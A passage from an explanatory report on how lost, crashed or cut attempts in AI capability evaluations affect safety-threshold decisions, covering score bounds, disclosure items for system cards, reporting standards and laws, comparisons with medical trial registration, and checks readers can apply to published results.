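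If the developer's threshold is 50%, the range doesn't rule out that the model reached it, even though the model solved only 45% of the finished tasks. To reach 50% overall, it would have to solve 14 of the 20 lost tasks, or 70%. That seems unlikely if crashes mostly hit hard tasks, but quite possible if solving a task could cause a crash. If evaluators can show that the lost tasks were no easier for the model than the finished ones, they can lower the top of the range to 45% and rule out that the model reached the threshold.

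The team may not have to repeat all 20 tasks. Once the model fails seven of them, it can reach at most 49 successes out of 100, which settles the question. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) notes that a range can support a decision even when the exact value is unknown.

This range accounts only for the missing results, not for chance in the choice of the 100 tasks. If the team wants to generalise to similar tasks, adding a 95% margin of error widens the range to about 27% to 66%.

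Bounds are less useful for cuts made before launch. In the invented evaluation, the model succeeded in 68 of 350 usable attempts. Measured against the original plan of 1,000, its score could be anything from 6.8% to 71.8%. But the team dropped 600 of the planned attempts evenly and without seeing any results, so there is no reason to think they would have gone differently, and the standard error already accounts for them. Bounds make sense for the 50 attempts lost after launch, where they give a range of 17% to 29.5%, which includes the 20% threshold.

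### What to do when the result is inconclusive

A developer with such a result can act as though the model is over the threshold, test more, or go ahead on other evidence.

The argument for caution is that the two possible mistakes do different amounts of harm. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is over the threshold. Precautions are then worthwhile if missing a dangerous model would do more than nine times as much harm as restricting a safe one. That condition seems easily met for a model that could help with a serious cyberattack or a biological weapon. Caution also gives developers a reason to finish their tests. If an incomplete evaluation allowed a release to go ahead, a developer would gain from losing data. Capability tests with tight budgets already tend to understate what models can do, as AISI has found, so the errors don't cancel out.

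Treating every missing result as a warning also has drawbacks. Stronger safeguards can block legitimate work, including work by people who defend computer systems. With 20% of attempts missing, any model that solved between 30 and 49 of the 100 tasks would count as reaching the 50% threshold unless the developer could show otherwise. If that happened at every release, staff might stop taking the threshold seriously or raise it to compensate.

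More testing is often the cheapest way to make up for lost results. At the invented evaluation's price of $25 per task, repeating 20 tasks would cost $500, far less than a delayed launch. More testing helps less when the same tasks crash every time, the access window has closed, or the score is so close to the threshold that even a complete run would leave it within the margin of error.

It is reasonable to make a decision without the missing results when they couldn't change it. OpenAI was already treating the GPT-5.6 models as "High" for cybersecurity, so six more CVE-Bench tasks would not have added any safeguards at that level. Other evidence can also make up for missing results, but only if it covers the same ability. A good result on short hacking challenges is weak evidence about the long attacks that an evaluator failed to test.

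The case for caution seems stronger when a threshold guards against severe harm, provided that the precautions are temporary. The developer would repeat the lost attempts if it could, and keep the stronger safeguards until the upper bound fell below the threshold. This puts the burden of an incomplete test on the developer, which is best able to complete it. An outside evaluator can't guarantee either step, because it depends on the developer for access, but it can decline to call the model safe.

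Developers should set the rules for acting on a score before they see it. Huang and Shen's system allows four outcomes when it compares two agents: accept the new one, reject it, continue testing, or abstain because the budget has run out. The team fixes the required margin, the groups of tasks it must cover and the acceptable error rate beforehand. It also limits how many comparisons may remain undecided, because a rule could otherwise avoid almost all errors by abstaining on every close case. A safety policy must also state what happens to the model while the result is "abstain".

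## What must a report disclose for readers to judge the loss?

A developer may have sensible rules for incomplete evaluations and follow them, but outsiders can't check this from a score. For any evaluation that informs a safety decision, a report should give at least:

- the number of attempts planned, launched, finished and usable
- the cause of each loss, and the kinds of task it affected
- the rules for repeating attempts and for scoring failed ones
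- the limits on tokens, time and memory, and how many attempts reached them
- any task, setting, model version or whole evaluation that the team planned but didn't run
- the score with lost attempts counted as failures, and again with them counted as successes
- the date of the plan and of any changes, and whether anyone had seen scores by then

The table fills in this list for the invented evaluation, with a few extra details made up for the purpose.

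| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Planned | 1,000 attempts (100 tasks × 10) |
| Launched | 400 attempts (100 tasks × 4) |
| Finished | 372 |
| Usable | 350 (coverage 35%) |
| Causes of loss | Cost re-estimate 600, crashes 28, missing or unreadable files 22 |
| Losses after launch, by task | 9 of 240 attempts at short tasks, 41 of 160 at long ones |
| Repeats | None, because the budget had run out |
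| Scoring | Score leaves out crashes and lost files; attempts that reached a limit count as failures |
| Limits | 20 million tokens and eight hours per attempt; 6 attempts reached one |
| Planned but not run | Nothing else |
| Score | 68 of 350 (19.4%); threshold 20% |
| Score with the 50 losses after launch as failures | 17.0% |
| Score with the 50 losses after launch as successes | 29.5% |
| Plan | Approved 2 March; cut to 4 attempts per task on 16 March, before any scores |

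Readers can see that 19.4% is not a clear pass when the report also gives the scores with the lost attempts counted as successes and as failures. They also need the breakdown by task, because the team lost 26% of its attempts at long tasks but only 4% of those at short ones. A reader who knew only that 50 of 400 attempts were missing might assume that the losses were spread evenly.

Disclosure adds little work for safety staff, who are already short of time before a release. The harness logs contain most of these numbers, so staff have to add only the plan and the reasons for changing it. If nothing went wrong, one sentence is enough. *Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026), a study of AI agents with simulated personalities, states that its researchers excluded no unit "because of a run failure or missing evaluation".

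A report can disclose even a messy history of failed runs in one paragraph. *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks* (2026), a study of software for AI agents, lists five earlier runs that its researchers discarded. Four stopped during data collection, and one failed a later check because the researchers' own software rejected valid data. After fixing the code, they started over with the same tasks and thresholds. They also disclosed that a search had accidentally shown them fragments of results from the discarded runs. Readers need to know this because researchers who have seen results could restart a run for the wrong reason.

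Reporting all this takes a lot of work when a system card covers dozens of evaluations. A developer could publish the full list for evaluations tied to a threshold and only the planned and usable numbers for the rest. Software should fill in as much as possible, because few developers have adopted documentation that requires manual work, as *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) observes.

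### STREAM

STREAM is a reporting standard for benchmarks that test a model's chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew it up in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, and a report can satisfy each one fully, partly or not at all.

For full marks on the criteria relevant to lost testing, a developer has to state how many questions or tasks the model attempted, how many the original test contains and how it chose any subset. It also has to give the number of runs, the token or time limit and the model version. If it did not test the model under other conditions, such as with weaker safeguards, it has to say so.

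These criteria would still miss nearly all of the loss in the invented evaluation. The developer could report 100 tasks out of 100 and four runs, and get full marks for both numbers. It would not have to mention that it had planned ten runs, because the standard covers only the runs it conducted. No criterion covers crashed attempts, lost files or abandoned evaluations. Requiring developers to report the planned number of runs and the number of usable attempts would close most of this gap.

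*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report satisfied 16 of 23 criteria at least partly. Individual evaluations did much worse. The best-documented ones at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria in the o3 report, 11 of 23 in the Claude report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

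None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. One of these covers the methods used to bring out a model's full ability, and a report must give its token and time limits to get full marks for it. A report can fail that criterion for other reasons, so some of the three may have disclosed their limits. Another covers whether the report states what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion, and whether the developer had registered this in advance.

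The study's three authors also helped write STREAM, but they sent their assessments to the companies and invited objections before finishing. The reports they assessed came out before STREAM existed. They chose these reports partly for their unusual detail, so other reports from that period were probably worse. Their impression is that reporting has improved over time.

Developers can reasonably object that some details of a biological test are dangerous to publish. UK AISI, summarising a meeting of government institutes, says it is an open question how much to share, because sharing methods can help others reproduce a worrying capability. Under STREAM, a developer can leave out sensitive details if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government institute, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them.

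This objection is weak for most of the items listed above. Knowing that 28 attempts crashed doesn't help anyone make a weapon. The names of missing tasks could be useful to an attacker, as could a breakdown showing which steps of an attack the model can perform. A developer could show those details to a government institute and still publish the totals.

### Codes and laws

The main European rules are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies have a strong reason to sign because, as CSET explains, EU regulators presume that a company following it complies with the AI Act.

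A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice must submit a report on a model's risks before release, covering its analysis, its safeguards and any external evaluations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes the requirement for a published summary, which only has to contain "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards, so a company could comply without giving any counts.

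The Code considers 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. That much time should reduce losses, but readers won't know about the remaining ones unless the report discloses them. An evaluator could have the full 20 days, finish half of its plan and report only that half.

The same is true of AEF-1, a 2025 standard for the conditions under which outside evaluators work. It requires "sufficient technical access" to assess the characteristics under test (quoted in Charnock et al.), but an evaluator with that access can still run out of money or lose its files.

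California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers of the most powerful AI models to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require them to disclose how many attempts they planned or completed, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Describing a half-finished evaluation as complete might break that rule, but leaving out the original plan probably wouldn't.

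SB 53 also partly addresses the problem of secrecy. A developer may remove information from a published document to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full version for five years.

New York's legislature passed a stricter rule in its RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have required developers to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat their tests. Those records would have included the settings and the number of repeats, but not necessarily the number originally planned. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

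Government evaluators have gone further than legislators in recommending advance plans. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK, the US and the EU, describes preregistration as best practice in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Evaluators who preregister write and approve both the experiments and draft reports of the results before they start work on the model. A draft report with blank spaces for the scores would make a dropped test easy to spot.

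The guidance also recommends that evaluators keep full logs, label each run by purpose, and document every problem and whether it justified a rerun. However, it covers how to run evaluations and does not require evaluators to publish the planned counts. It also formally excludes propensity evaluations and tests of AI agents, even though agent tests are the most exposed to crashes and cost overruns. It does note that many of its practices apply to agents too.

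### Leaderboards and shared databases

Organisations that run public leaderboards have simpler rules. ARC Prize kept its partial scores for o3 and o4-mini off its leaderboard, and Epoch AI normally clears all errors before it publishes a score. Neither needs to register a plan for each model, because both normally give every model the same tasks. ARC Prize also has a standing rule of one run per model, so readers know the planned number of attempts before the test begins.

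A safety team could do the same by publishing a standard design, such as 100 tasks with ten attempts each, and reporting any exceptions to it. The drawback is that a new kind of model may need new tests, and a team that sticks to the old design to keep results comparable could miss a new danger.

Databases that collect results from many sources have to accept whatever evaluators have recorded. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared format and public database covering more than 22,000 models. The format requires few fields because a strict standard would have excluded most existing results. Version 0.2.0 has optional fields for token and time limits and for the number of samples, but none for planned attempts or infrastructure errors.

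The database could help expose selective reruns because each run has its own identifier and nobody can overwrite an accepted record, so a second run can't silently replace the first. When two sources disagree about a model's score, the database keeps both, as it did with scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B on the same benchmark. But a team can still hide a bad run by not submitting it.

Reuel and colleagues used these records to check whether about 102,000 results included the information readers need. The maximum output length was missing for 95.6% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For agent benchmarks, the limits on time, messages and tokens were always missing. No record linked to a preregistered plan. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, developers had filled in none of the basic settings, and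 outsiders had filled in 16.6% on average.

These figures count only what was entered in the database. If a developer gave a token limit in a footnote and nobody copied it, the limit counts as missing, so the true rate of disclosure is probably higher. Reuel and colleagues also didn't include fields in their database for decisions such as pilot runs and changes during a run, because published reports seldom mention them. They expect preregistration systems to record those decisions instead.

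| Rule or standard | Planned numbers | Final numbers |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Only the full size of a shortened test | Tasks and runs |
| EU Code of Practice | No | Results for the regulator, a high-level summary for the public |
| AEF-1's access requirement | No | No |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | No | Results of risk assessments, without a required count |
| International Network's guidance | Recommends an advance plan, with no duty to publish it | Full logs, with no duty to publish them |
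| ARC Prize | Follow from the puzzle set and the one-run rule | Yes, including partial results |
| Epoch AI | Follow from the chosen task set | Complete results, with rare exceptions |
| Every Eval Ever, version 0.2.0 | No field | Optional |

### What medicine adds

Medical researchers disclose lost data by using a public registry and a flow diagram together. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling the first patient. The registry entry includes the planned number of participants and the outcomes the researchers intend to measure. On ClinicalTrials.gov, researchers replace the planned number with the actual one when the trial ends, but the site keeps earlier versions of the entry.

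CONSORT, a reporting standard for randomised trials, includes a flow diagram. It shows how many people the researchers considered, how many they assigned to each treatment, how many dropped out and how many they analysed, with reasons for the losses. A similar diagram for an AI evaluation would show how many attempts were launched, how many finished and how many were usable.

The largest loss in the invented evaluation was the 600 attempts that the team cut before launch. The diagram would omit them because it would start with the attempts launched, so readers would find them only in a registered plan.

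Some evidence suggests that registration changes what researchers report. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined large trials funded by the US heart institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published afterwards. Researchers began to register their main outcomes in advance around that year, and the drop is what one would expect if they had previously been choosing the outcomes that looked best. But the treatments given to comparison groups, among other things, also changed over the same period, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

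Registering a plan doesn't ensure that researchers will disclose changes to it. In the COMPare project, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial published in five leading medical journals over six weeks against its registry entry or earlier protocol. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, which requires researchers to declare any change to their planned outcomes. Of 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies serious enough for the team to write to the journal. On average, the published papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added about five undeclared new outcomes each. The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters.

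COMPare supports the objection that registration can become a formality, since researchers filed their plans and then departed from them without saying so. But outsiders could find these changes only because the plans were public. People outside an AI company usually can't check its system card this way. For AI evaluations, someone independent has to compare the plan with the report and needs the power to demand a correction. A regulator or a government institute could do this. A journal's main sanction is refusing to publish, which has no equivalent when a company publishes its own system card.

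Readers also need to check a plan's date. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers about AI, followed a public plan that included its policy for missing values, and it lists its departures from that plan. It reports that the plan's timestamp is earlier than the manuscript's release, which is useful but doesn't by itself show that the researchers wrote the plan before seeing the data. For a safety evaluation, readers need to compare the plan's date with that of the first attempt on the model.

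Evaluators often have good reasons to change a plan. A task may turn out to be impossible, or a model may behave in a way that calls for a new test. STREAM allows developers to change a registered interpretation as long as they acknowledge the change. The study that applied STREAM suggests that developers publish an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk, without binding themselves to it. This is a sensible compromise for judgments that combine many kinds of evidence. A change in the number of attempts is much simpler to report, since a developer can give the old number, the new number, the date and the reason in one line.

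A developer that can't reveal its evaluation plan before a release could publish a hash of the plan, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is edited even slightly. The developer would later show the plan to an auditor or the public, who could recompute the hash to confirm that the text had not changed. The file should include some random characters so that nobody can work out its contents by testing guesses. The developer should also publish a hash for only one plan per evaluation, because with several it could reveal only the plan that best fits the results.

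### Checks on an existing system card

When a system card discloses none of this, readers can still look for signs of missing tests. The easiest check is to compare the number of tasks with the published size of the benchmark. A score based on 477 coding tasks or 34 web vulnerabilities should prompt readers to ask about the rest, because the full benchmarks have 500 and 40, respectively. A round number can also come from a partial set, as with OpenAI's 30 data-science competitions, which came from a set of 75.

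Sample sizes should also match between models in the same chart, as they didn't in Anthropic's Cybench results for Claude Mythos Preview. If a card gives no sample size, a margin of error may reveal it. For a success rate p with a 95% margin of error m, both written as fractions, the number of independent attempts is roughly:

n = p × (1 − p) × (1.96 / m)²

Under the standard formula for a 95% margin of error, a score of 20% with a margin of 4.2 points implies about 350 attempts. The formula doesn't work if the evaluators adjusted the margin for repeated attempts at the same tasks, so a mismatch between the implied and reported number of attempts may only reflect a better statistical method.

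A percentage can also be impossible for the stated number of attempts. If the invented evaluation's report gave a score of 19.4% and mentioned only the 400 attempts launched, a reader could work out that something was missing, because 77 successes would give 19.25% and 78 would give 19.5%. This check doesn't work if the grader gives partial credit or if the score is an average over tasks with different numbers of attempts. Psychologists use a similar check, called GRIM, to find errors in published averages.

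A card should report the reasoning effort and token budget for every model in a comparison as carefully as it reports the counts, because a low limit can make a model look less capable than it is.

Readers also need to know the format of the test. OpenAI's o3 report used a version of a virology test in which the model picks one answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires picking every correct answer. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* reports that o3 scored 44% on that version and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio published its recommended version only afterwards, but a reader who looked only at the test's name would still have missed the improvement.

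Readers can find dropped tests by checking whether each evaluation in a developer's previous system card appears in the new one. This comparison would reveal OpenAI's two dropped monitoring tests even if OpenAI had not explained their removal. Saved copies are best for this because developers sometimes revise a card after publishing it. The developer may explain in the new card that earlier models had saturated a missing test or that its grader was faulty. A missing test is more concerning when the developer gives no explanation.

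These checks can't establish why a number is odd. A missing task may have been broken, and a smaller sample may have been planned from the start. The checks also can't show whether the missing results would have raised or lowered the score. Outside results could help, but they are rare. In Reuel and colleagues' database, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs have results from only one party.

The checks are weakest for private tests and for new ones, which have no earlier version to compare against. If a developer plans a new evaluation, abandons it halfway and never mentions it, every number in the system card can still be correct and consistent. Outsiders would learn of the evaluation only from a plan filed beforehand or from someone who worked on it.
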